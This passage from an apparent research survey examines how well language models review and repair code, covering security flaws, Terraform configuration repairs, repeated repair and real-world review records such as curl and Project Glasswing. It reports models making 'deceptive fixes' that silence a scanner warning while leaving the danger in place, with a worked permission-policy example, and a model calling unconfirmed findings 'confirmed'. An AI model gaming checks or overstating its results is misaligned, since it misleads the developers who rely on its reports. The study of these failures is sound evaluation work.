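OpenAI's coding agent Codex translated the main parts of the proof, including this limit, into Lean. Schmitt and colleagues then checked by hand that the formal statements had the intended meaning. ProofCouncil had also proved a more precise bound, *h*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1/2) exp(*C*√(log *n*)) for some constant *C*. Lean has not checked that bound, so confidence in it depends on the written proof and the experts who read it.

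## Security reviews and configuration repairs tested beyond the first check

A program with a security flaw can pass every ordinary test, because the flaw only matters when someone supplies an input the author did not expect. Researchers confirm such flaws by proving that a dangerous input exists, by running an attack, or by using a scanner that searches the code for known bad patterns. Scanning usually takes the least effort, but an edit can stop the scanner's warnings without fixing the flaw.

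### Models reviewing their own vulnerable code

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write code for 50 security-sensitive tasks. Each model then received those of its own programs that had a proven flaw and reviewed them for vulnerabilities without a scanner report.

The proofs came from Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. A typical flaw was in this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` integers of four bytes each:

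```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap around to zero at 2^32. If `n` is 2^30 + 1, multiplying it by 4, the number of bytes in each integer, therefore gives 4 instead of 4,294,967,300. The program reserves room for one integer and may then write more than a billion.

The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18. But the test included no safe programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Mistral Large may have called every program vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux also don't say whether a review had to name the proven flaw to count.

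The proof of this flaw is also limited because its formula assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C does this multiplication with 64 bits, so a positive 32-bit `n` is too small to cause the overflow. A reviewer who accepted the line for that reason would be right about those computers. Blain and Noiseux did run attacks on seven selected flaws from the wider study, and six of the attacks worked. They founded Cobalt AI, whose tool supplied the proofs.

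They think models know about these flaws but don't apply the knowledge while writing code. In a separate test, telling the models to follow security best practice only lowered the share of programs in which the tool found a flaw from 64.8% to 60.8%. This result fits their interpretation, but it could also fit if models tend to find fault with any code they are asked to review.

### Noticing a risk and leaving it in

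*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined what models write in their reasoning before they deliver a program. Six open models attempted 173 tasks from two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 13% and 61% of the programs that passed the functional tests failed a security test and were counted as insecure.

Han and colleagues searched the reasoning for words containing "secur" or "vulnerab". For GLM-5.3-Flash on CWEval, 13.2% of all working programs were insecure, compared with 5.4% of those whose reasoning contained such a word. For MiniMax-M3 on SecCodeBench, both figures were 61.1%, so working programs were no more likely to be secure when the reasoning mentioned security. The word search is crude, since a model can reason carefully about an attack without using such words.

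A model can lose track of a risk it has already identified. In one case, Qwen3.6-35B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, it noted that the characters `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. It reviewed the draft, judged the checks sufficient and delivered the code unchanged. An attacker who enters `evil.com#` can therefore send the request to evil.com, because everything after the `#` no longer counts as part of the domain.

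Han and colleagues' scanning rules also give a rough measure of how often models fix their own vulnerable code unprompted. In 45 runs, the model drafted vulnerable code in its reasoning and fixed it before delivering a secure program. In another 299 runs, the rules flagged code in the reasoning and the delivered program was insecure. The models therefore repaired about 13% of these drafts. More than half of the repairs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote far more reasoning after its drafts than the other models did.

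### Unaided review compared with scanner warnings

Han and colleagues then tested explicit self-review on two of the models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They used tasks on which the model had delivered insecure code at least once in five unassisted attempts. In one version, they told the model that the code would run in production under strict security requirements, and instructed it to reread its draft and fix any weaknesses. In other versions, they replaced this prompt with warnings from the scanner Semgrep, given either after the model finished its answer or in the middle of its reasoning.

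The table combines the results for both models and both benchmarks, with 765 runs per row. All figures are percentages.

| | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 9.8 | 84.8 | 5.4 |
| Told to reread and fix the draft | 60.4 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| Standard scanner rules, warning during reasoning | 25.5 | 60.3 | 14.2 |
| Custom scanner rules, warning after the answer | 80.4 | 2.0 | 17.6 |
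| Custom scanner rules, warning during reasoning | 84.3 | 1.3 | 14.4 |

The second row shows a much better result for unaided self-review than most results on reasoning problems. Part of the gain may come from better first drafts, because the prompt mentioned security before the model wrote any code. Part may be chance, because Han and colleagues chose tasks on which the model had already failed at least once. The share of programs that did not work nearly tripled.

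The researchers read all 187 runs in which the model delivered insecure code despite the prompt. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it declined to fix it, arguing that the user had not asked for a fix or that another part of the system would handle the problem. In other cases the fix was incomplete. One program blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects, which an attacker could use to reach those addresses. Models in the mathematics experiments mostly failed to find the error, whereas here the model had often found it but failed to repair it or chose not to try.

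A language model wrote the custom rules after seeing insecure programs for the same tasks, an advantage that an ordinary scanner lacks. When Han and colleagues built rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs on those tasks but only 7% on the others. The last two rows of the table therefore show what accurate, specific feedback could achieve. With Semgrep's standard rules, the models did less than half as well as when they were told to reread, because 392 of the 461 insecure programs never triggered a warning.

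Scanners also raise false alarms. To test how models respond to them, Han and colleagues wrote deliberately faulty rules for 15 tasks that both models had always solved securely. One rule flagged any use of Python's hashing library, although the task was to compute a hash. In a sample of runs where the warning came after the answer, the models accepted it 75% of the time. For Qwen, false alarms at that stage raised the share of non-working programs from 5.3% to 14.7%. When the warning came during the reasoning, Qwen's share stayed at 2.7%, and the models explicitly rejected the warning in 45% of the sampled runs. Each of Qwen's percentages is based on 75 runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. A model's deference to a tool's report, which Liu and Gao measured for existing code, may therefore depend partly on when the report arrives.

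### Warnings written before the code

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models to list five vulnerabilities that their code for a Python task might contain, then write the code with that list in the prompt. The models were predicting flaws rather than reviewing code, but the question is still whether the risks they named were the real ones. Each task's designers had a target vulnerability in mind.

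In SecCodePLT, the largest of three benchmarks, GPT-4o's five hints included the target vulnerability in 71% of tasks, and its descriptions were nearly always accurate. CodeLlama 7B named the target in 25% of tasks, and fewer than half of those descriptions were accurate. GPT-4o judged the accuracy of all the hints, including its own, but human raters mostly agreed with it on a sample of 80.

Counting a hint as correct if it names the target is a generous standard. In one task, computing a Fibonacci number with a loop, the target was an infinite loop. GPT-4o warned that the function could run forever if nothing stopped the loop. That is true of nearly any loop, so a correct hint can contain little information. Requiring exactly five hints also encourages padding.

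The hints clearly helped GPT-4o most when they were correct. The table shows the percentage of the programs it wrote in which the scanner CodeQL found the target vulnerability, before and after adding the hints.

| GPT-4o's hints | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the target accurately | 13.9 → 0.0 | 27.9 → 6.6 | 27.1 → 10.6 |
| Did not name the target | 17.6 → 8.2 | 22.0 → 18.6 | 5.4 → 6.2 |

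On SecCodePLT, hints about the wrong vulnerability still halved the rate, which suggests that any reminder about security has some effect. The hints' accuracy doesn't necessarily explain the rest of the difference, because a model may name the target vulnerability more often on tasks where it can also avoid that vulnerability more easily.

Weaker models gained less, and some got worse. GPT-3.5's rate on SecurityEval rose from 12.4% to 22.3% when it used its own hints. Across all eight models, the hints lowered the average rate by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

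Two gaps in the measurement could make these results look better than they are. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the programs still worked, and a program can avoid a vulnerability by not doing the task. CodeQL also misses flaws. Blain and Noiseux ran it on 90 programs with proven flaws, and it found none of those flaws.

### Repair from a scanner's report

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave each model CodeQL's reports on its programs and asked it to repair them. This is self-correction with outside feedback, because CodeQL has already found the flaw. On SecurityEval, the share of GPT-4o's programs with any flaw fell from 41.3% to 13.2%.

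Another version added an element of self-critique by having the model explain why the reported code was dangerous and how to correct it, then use that explanation to make the repair. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of programs with the target vulnerability.

| Feedback | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's report | −1.7 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
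| Model's own explanation of the report | −1.6 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

On average, then, adding the models' explanations to the reports did not improve the repairs. GPT-4o benefited on SecCodePLT, where its rate of flawed programs fell to 7.7% with its own explanations and 9.7% with the reports alone. Smaller models sometimes did worse. With its own explanations, Llama 3.1 8B ended with flaws in 51.4% of its SecurityEval programs, up from 40.5% before the repair. That rise is odd because programs that passed CodeQL should not have needed repair, and repairing only the others cannot increase the number of flawed programs. The two figures may come from different sets of first drafts.

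The experiment used CodeQL both to report the flaws and to check the repairs, so an edit that hid a flaw from CodeQL without removing it would have counted as a success.

### Infrastructure written as code

That problem is easiest to see in infrastructure configurations, the text files in which many companies describe their cloud servers, databases and access permissions. **Terraform**, a widely used tool, reads these files and creates or changes the resources they describe. One wrong line can open a private database to the internet while everything appears to work normally.

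A scanner such as Checkov compares a configuration file with a long list of rules before deployment. One rule requires a public website's load balancer to redirect unencrypted requests to an encrypted connection, and another requires certain stored settings to be encrypted. The rules check the text of the file, which is only an indirect measure of how secure the running system will be.

There is very little evidence on whether models can review their own configurations unaided. Both main experiments on repair gave the model a scanner's report, and one deliberately excluded methods in which a model refines its work using its own critique. The results on Python and C are a weak guide to configurations, because a configuration's safety often depends on how several resources and permissions combine. The findings below therefore concern repair after a scanner has identified the problem.

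### A warning removed and a permission left in place

Suppose a reporting program needs to read files from one storage area, called `reports`. Its permission policy contains a single statement:

```
Allow   action: every storage action   on: everything
```

The policy lets the program read, change or delete any file in the company's storage. Suppose also that a scanner has a rule against unrestricted permissions but examines only the first statement of each policy. It issues a warning, and a model responds with this repair:

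```
Allow   action: read                   on: reports
Allow   action: every storage action   on: everything
```

The first statement is now narrow, so the warning disappears. But the provider allows a request if any statement permits it and none forbids it, so the program can still delete every file. The new first statement has no effect, because the second already permits everything it does. A real repair would delete the second statement.

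This is a deceptive fix. Terraform would accept the file because its syntax is correct. The scanner's result would suggest that the problem was solved, and the edit would look like a sensible new restriction to a developer who skimmed it. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to work out what the whole policy allows.

### TerraProbe's layers of checking

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested how well LLM repairs to configuration files hold up under further checks. Three models were given Terraform files, each with one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal correction. They had a single attempt, could not run anything and were not told the warning's purpose. Of the files, 68 came from public projects and 28 contained a planted defect, so the models were not repairing their own work.

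The table shows how many of the 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the main model, passed each check.

| Check | Repairs that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted warning is gone | 80 | 83.3% |
| The file has no Checkov warnings at all | 10 | 10.4% |
| Terraform accepts the file's structure | 87 | 90.6% |
| Terraform can plan the changes it would make | 38 | 39.6% |
| The plan can be compared with the original | 37 | 38.5% |

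GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results. GPT-4o removed 89.6% of the targeted warnings and left 8.3% of the files fully clean, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed 87.5% of the warnings and left 12.5% of the files fully clean.

Few files came out clean partly because the models followed instructions, so the low figure doesn't mean that most repairs failed. The prompt told the models to address only the one warning and leave unrelated resources alone, so a perfect repair of a file with five warnings would leave four.

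The fall at the planning stage also occurred because many of the public files depended on components missing from the test environment, so they could not produce a plan even before the repair. Only 14 of the 68 repairs to public files reached the final comparison. When Alsaid and colleagues supplied some of the missing components, 45 did.

### How many fixes were deceptive

People then examined the repairs that had reached the final comparison and judged whether each had removed the underlying danger. All three models did well on the planted defects. Of 23 repairs per model, the reviewers accepted all but one of Claude's, and none was deceptive. The 14 repairs per model to public files looked very different:

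| Model | Real fix | Deceptive fix | Warning still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Deceptive fixes therefore made up 57% to 71% of these repairs. Gemini's rate is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. The sample is also unusual because it contains only the files that happened to work in the test environment. After Alsaid and colleagues supplied missing parts, the reviewers judged 31 more of Gemini's repairs and found no deceptive fixes. If the two groups do not overlap, as the totals suggest, 10 of Gemini's 45 repairs were deceptive, or 22%.

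Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involved the same check, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against unrestricted permissions. In one case, the model limited some storage actions to specific targets but kept an unrestricted statement elsewhere in the policy. In another, it replaced full control over every user account with read-only access to every account. "Deceptive" is a harsh label for that incomplete repair, because it did reduce the danger.

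It is unclear what the check looks for. Alsaid and colleagues give its number as CKV2_AWS_11. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Checkov, describes a rule numbered APPSEC2_AWS_11 in *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. That rule flags missing records of network traffic, and the two numbers may well refer to the same rule. In that case, rearranging permissions would not clear the warning, and nine of the ten cases could not have happened as described. Some of the reported percentages are also impossible. For example, Alsaid and colleagues report that 80% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes triggered a new warning, which would be 7.2 fixes.

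The study is therefore better at explaining how a deceptive fix works than at showing how common such fixes are. Its models are also old, and the prompt left out what the warning was meant to prevent. Alsaid and colleagues suggest including this would reduce deceptive fixes, but they have not tested it.

Further automatic checks could catch some of these fixes. Nine of Gemini's ten triggered a new Checkov warning, so rerunning the full scanner would have shown that something else had changed. But 10 of its 23 correct repairs to planted defects also triggered new warnings. Alsaid and colleagues also wrote a short program that searches the planned changes for unrestricted permissions. They report that it catches all nine cases involving permissions, but give no results for correct repairs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

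### Repeated repair

Further attempts let a model correct a bad repair, but they can also undo things that were right. Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied this in *Does Fixing Break Security?* with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. The models wrote Terraform files for 458 tasks, then repaired their own files for up to five rounds using error messages from Terraform and Checkov. Varying the prompts and settings produced 5,968 sequences of file versions.

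Agyekum and Santos counted a regression when a security check passed in one version and failed in the next. The difficulty is that one check can apply to several resources in the same file. They therefore counted in two ways:

- The standard count includes any check that at least one resource passed before the repair and at least one failed after it.
- The strict count includes only checks that every relevant resource passed before the repair and every one failed after it.

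Regressions appeared in 13.8% of sequences under the standard count and 3.3% under the strict count. Agyekum and Santos conclude that most apparent regressions are measurement artefacts and that 3.3% is the defensible figure.

Both counts can be wrong, however. If a file describes two storage areas, only one of them encrypted, and a repair changes neither, the standard count still records a regression, because one area passed before the repair and the other fails after it. If both areas were encrypted and the repair removes encryption from one, the strict count misses this loss of security because the other area still passes. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

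The per-sequence figures understate the risk of each repair round, because a sequence ended as soon as its file passed every check and many files were never repaired. Among the 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions with Checkov results for both, 24.8% contained a regression under the standard count and 5.2% under the strict one.

Repair helped on balance. The share of checks passed rose from 73% in the first versions to 83.4% after four rounds, then slipped to 82.6% after the fifth. Earlier studies had reported the best version so far at each round, which hides regressions because that figure can never fall. More than a third of the regressions in the standard count disappeared in later rounds. The rounds that caused regressions changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, and most involved adding, removing or reorganising resources, so small edits seem safer than rewrites. However, all these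 results were measured with Checkov, so a deceptive fix would have counted as an improvement.

Results for ordinary code look worse. Agyekum and Santos cite a 2025 experiment by Shukla and colleagues in which vulnerabilities in C and Java code increased by 37.6% after five rounds. That increase cannot be compared directly with the 13.8% and 3.3% figures, which are shares of sequences with at least one regression. A model can introduce regressions in a few files and still reduce the total number of flaws, as Gemini and Mistral apparently did with Terraform.

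Agyekum and Santos also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that 43.7% of GPT-4o's repair sequences for general code ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. Using a scanner to decide which versions to accept raised the rate of what Chen and colleagues call latent degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. Scanning can therefore make the accepted code look safer while some of it becomes less secure.

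## Records from review systems in use

Companies that use language models to review real code record what developers do with each reported flaw, because they rarely have a test, a proof or a planted bug to check it against. These records cover far more code than any benchmark, but a developer can act on a false report or ignore a true one.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the cost of a comment

OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write pull requests and to review them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the reviewer and how the company's engineers responded to it. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. An earlier setup, in which GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms.

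The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They treat a comment as worth making when this sum is positive:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The saving is the time a developer gains by learning about a real bug. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. If catching the bug now saves two hours, the comment is worth making once it has a 21% chance of being correct. If catching it saves 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 86%. If it saves only 5 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct. A reviewer that follows this rule will therefore withhold some comments about real flaws.

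Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between missed bugs and false alarms an opinionated guess and let developers change it with written instructions. For the automated checks OpenAI uses while training models to write code, they instead prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. The gap could mean that the reviewer is wrong slightly more often about Codex's code, or that people care less about polishing code they did not write. These percentages don't measure any flaws in the other 64% of Codex's pull requests, where the reviewer made no comment.

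A separate test measured recall on known bugs in OpenAI's own codebase. The reviewer found a consistently larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. Self-leniency could explain this, as could a misconception shared by the writer and the reviewer. But the two sets contained different bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues suggest that those in Codex's code may be harder to find. Having an unrelated model review both sets would help separate these explanations.

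An earlier OpenAI reviewer had reported each of the known bugs, and a person had confirmed it. The test therefore excludes bugs that both generations of reviewer tend to miss. If the earlier reviewer also missed more of the bugs in model-written code, the true gap in recall is larger than the measured one.

### What a developer's reaction proves

Anthropic sells a similar product, in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of its own pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The announcement doesn't give the share of the reviewed code that Claude had written.

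The rise from 16% to 54% shows that the reviewer comments more often than people did, but not how many of its comments are right. The under-1% figure is better evidence, but it counts only the findings that engineers marked as incorrect. Suppose engineers fix 45 of 100 findings, mark one as incorrect and do nothing about the other 54. Even if every fix addressed a real bug, the share of real findings could be anywhere from 45% to 99%.

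The apparent error rate of CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial code reviewer, depends heavily on whether unanswered comments are counted. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 open-source projects, dated between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers had replied to only 31,073 of them, and in 7,570 of those replies they rejected the comment because the problem did not exist. Those rejections make up 24% of the comments with a reply but only 2% of all comments. A company could truthfully report the 2% figure, which would make the error rate look less than a tenth as high.

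Among the comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion with colleagues. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, so disputes are probably overrepresented in these figures. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly fit another category. A question to CodeRabbit would therefore have counted as a rejection.

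Rejection also doesn't prove that a flaw was invented. In 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but did not suit the developer. For example, CodeRabbit flagged a function that did not handle errors, and the developer answered that the code was only a prototype. A clearer false alarm was CodeRabbit's "critical" warning that a page would request data forever. The developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page of data, so the loop ends by itself. Both comments sound reasonable, and only someone who knows the project can tell which one is valid.

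The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among rejected comments, the share that Lin and colleagues classed as invalid suggestions fell, while the share rejected because of a developer's preferences or deliberate compromises grew.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead counted how often somebody marked the discussion under an agent's comment as resolved, across 341 Python projects on GitHub. GitHub's Copilot did best by this measure. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all comments that were both resolved and about a functional defect, meaning a missing or broken feature.

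| Agent | Comments | Marked resolved | Resolved and about a functional defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13.2% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59.1% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 48.5% |

Copilot's resolved comments were more often about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. A reviewer that makes easily accepted suggestions can therefore have a higher resolution rate than one that reports possible bugs. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a code change that the developer could apply directly, which measures convenience as much as correctness.

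The "resolved" mark is also unreliable, because a developer can close a discussion on GitHub without changing anything or fix a problem without closing the discussion. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them (24%) and said it was wrong in 67 (14%).

A code change is stronger evidence than silence, but its value depends on who makes the change. Trębacz and colleagues note that code authors often use Codex to address the reviewer's comments. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, agents often altered correct work after a false accusation, so an agent's change may show only that it deferred to the reviewer. The number of bugs that reach users would be a better measure. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no figures.

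### Products that review their own pull requests

Public GitHub records show how often AI products review their own code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 of them received a review from an AI product. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, a different product reviewed it in 45,269, and some pull requests received both kinds of review. Copilot reviewing its own code accounts for 80% of the self-reviews, so the totals mostly describe one company's product.

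If products were lenient towards their own code, they might be expected to comment on it less. Three of the four products with enough data did the opposite:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by another product | Comments per pull request by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

This is weak evidence against self-leniency, because each product reviewed different code in the two groups. The size of a change alone can greatly affect the count. Anthropic's reviewer reports an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines. The type of work matters too. CodeRabbit suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. The higher averages also come from a minority of pull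 requests with very many comments, and the two groups differ little for a typical pull request.

The number of comments also doesn't show how many were correct. A product that made three comments about naming in its own code but missed every serious bug would look strict by this count. One product may also use several models, and two products may share one, so product names don't reliably show whether the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers from the same, related and unrelated models.

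### Security reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, have kept an unusually open record of the security reports they receive. They judge each report themselves, which is much better evidence of whether a flaw is real than a resolved discussion. People wrote most of curl's code, so the record is about models reviewing other authors' work rather than their own.

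Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year by early July described a genuine vulnerability. Each report took three or four members of the security team at least half an hour, so the 19 other reports for every genuine one took at least 28 hours of the team's time. The 5% doesn't measure any model's precision, because Stenberg classed only about 20% of the reports as "AI slop". The remaining three-quarters were neither genuine nor clearly machine-written, though he suspected AI in many of them. Curl also paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, which encouraged people to submit even doubtful reports.

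A year later, in May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Most were still not vulnerabilities. In one week that April, the team received seven reports and eventually confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026. Seven reports are too few to estimate a rate, but Stenberg said that the reports, mostly written with AI help, often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which fits later results. Even so, by 12 June the project had eighteen vulnerabilities to announce with its next release.

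Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, reviewed curl in May 2026. Its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in about 178,000 lines of code. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent several hours on the five and found one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives, which described limitations already stated in curl's documentation.

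The model itself called the findings "confirmed". According to the report's notes on method, copies of the model read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each possible flaw against the source code before recording it. This check was a form of self-critique, applied to the model's findings rather than to code it had written. It failed to remove three of the five. A maintainer knew what curl promises its users, which the model could not learn by rereading the code.

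Mythos was more accurate about bugs it did not classify as vulnerabilities. The same report described about twenty of these, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. He concluded that AI tools find far more flaws than older code analysers, but he saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the other AI tools the curl project had used.

Anthropic began scanning curl regularly in November 2026 through OSS Scanner, a service that sends its findings to the maintainers of open-source projects that sign up. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts on these, which Stenberg gives in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, with their verdicts on the Mythos report.

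| Reported as vulnerabilities | Total | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the second result, only 11% of the reported vulnerabilities were vulnerabilities, but 91% of the reports described a real flaw in the code, so whether the result looks good or bad depends on whether the question is about vulnerabilities or flaws of any kind. Earlier coverage gave a bleaker impression because it used an unfinished count. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that 19 of the first 34 findings "weren't vulnerabilities at all", though nearly all of them could still have been real bugs.

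### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic's own figures for Mythos come from a much larger scan, part of a security programme called Project Glasswing. By May 2026, the model had examined more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were valid and 1,094 (62.4%) were both valid and as serious as the model had said.

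Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic assessed nearly all of these findings. They tried to reproduce each problem, then judged its severity independently. A reproduced fault is much stronger evidence than an engineer's silence. The firms also found that 493 findings, or 28% of those assessed, were real but less serious than the model had claimed, an exaggeration that a true-or-false count would miss.

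Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a larger gap when project maintainers judged severity. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually rate a finding only when they publish a security advisory, so this comparison probably leaves out most of the findings they thought trivial.

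By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% of them valid, according to Anthropic's public dashboard for the programme (Anthropic, 2026). This was only 17% of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found by then. The firms and Anthropic prioritise serious findings, so the sample is not random and the rate may not hold for the unreviewed findings.

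The dashboard's definition of a **true positive** is also broad. It counts any finding that a firm confirms as real, including:

- a bug that somebody had already reported
- a bug that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach
- a bug outside the project's threat model, the set of attacks that the project promises to resist.

Anthropic uses this definition because the firms judge a report before the maintainer sees it, when nobody yet knows whether the maintainer will want to fix the problem. It acknowledges that a firm can be wrong in either direction, and calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

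In November, Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings it had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported findings duplicated other Anthropic findings, and that it had withdrawn some others. Duplicates don't make any finding false, but they inflate the number of flaws and can distort the share of findings that are valid. For example, if nine of ten findings are valid but five of the nine describe the same bug, the reviewer has found five different bugs and made one false claim, so 83% of its distinct claims are valid instead of 90%.

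### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, interprets the same dashboard as a record of failure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity points out that Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marked only 217 as fixed, more than 1,600 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. He questions how the true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated.

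The low number of fixes is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of those findings to maintainers. The dashboard lists 629 findings as patched, which is 12% of those reported. That count includes every finding fixed after it was reported, whether or not the maintainer replied. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger in September, and Anthropic has not fully explained it.

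Duplicates don't contradict the 94.2% either, because the definition counts them as valid. Nor do withdrawals, because Anthropic withdraws findings from the ledger for several reasons, some of them clerical, such as an edit that gives a finding a new entry. But Garrity is right that a maintainer cannot use the rate to predict how many reports will be new, serious and worth fixing, because the definition leaves out maintainers' later verdicts.

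His complaint about workload is also sound. Maintainers can ask for findings that no firm has checked, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings directly to them. According to the dashboard, these may include false positives. Maintainers, rather than paid reviewers, now have to separate the real flaws in these findings from the merely plausible ones.

### How both records can be accurate

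Much of the gap between a success rate of 90.6% and one of 11% or 20% comes from different definitions of "valid". Anthropic's firms count a report as valid if the bug is real, while curl's security team also requires it to be a vulnerability under the project's own rules. By the firms' standard, 91% of the 45 reports from OSS Scanner are valid, almost the same as Anthropic's 90.6% in May. The match is partly luck, since the two samples contain different findings, but it shows that the same reports can produce a high or low rate depending on the definition.

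The judges also know different things. A firm that reproduces a crash can show that the fault exists, but it may not know that the documentation tells programmers never to call the function that way. Under the dashboard's definition, a firm could have counted any of the three documented limitations in curl as valid findings that the maintainer would not fix. The Mythos report on curl would have scored between two and five out of five, depending on how many of those three the firm counted.

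Precision also falls when the reviewed software has fewer flaws to find. Curl's developers have tested and audited their code for years, and by May other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. A model could therefore have high precision across 1,000 projects and low precision on curl, even if it reads curl's code just as skillfully.

curl's 5% in 2025 covers reports that members of the public chose to submit, with or without AI, before Mythos existed, so it cannot be compared with either of Anthropic's rates. The later improvement could come from better models, more careful reporters or both. The improvement has not reduced the team's workload. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues and only more serious ones privately.

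## Experiments that change the feedback, the context or the training

Controlled experiments can change the model, the feedback or the number of attempts while holding the other two fixed. In records from products in use, all three vary together, so the records can't show why a revision helped. Most of the experiments described here use short programs, which tests can check, and models much smaller than the leading ones.

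### A failing test or just another attempt

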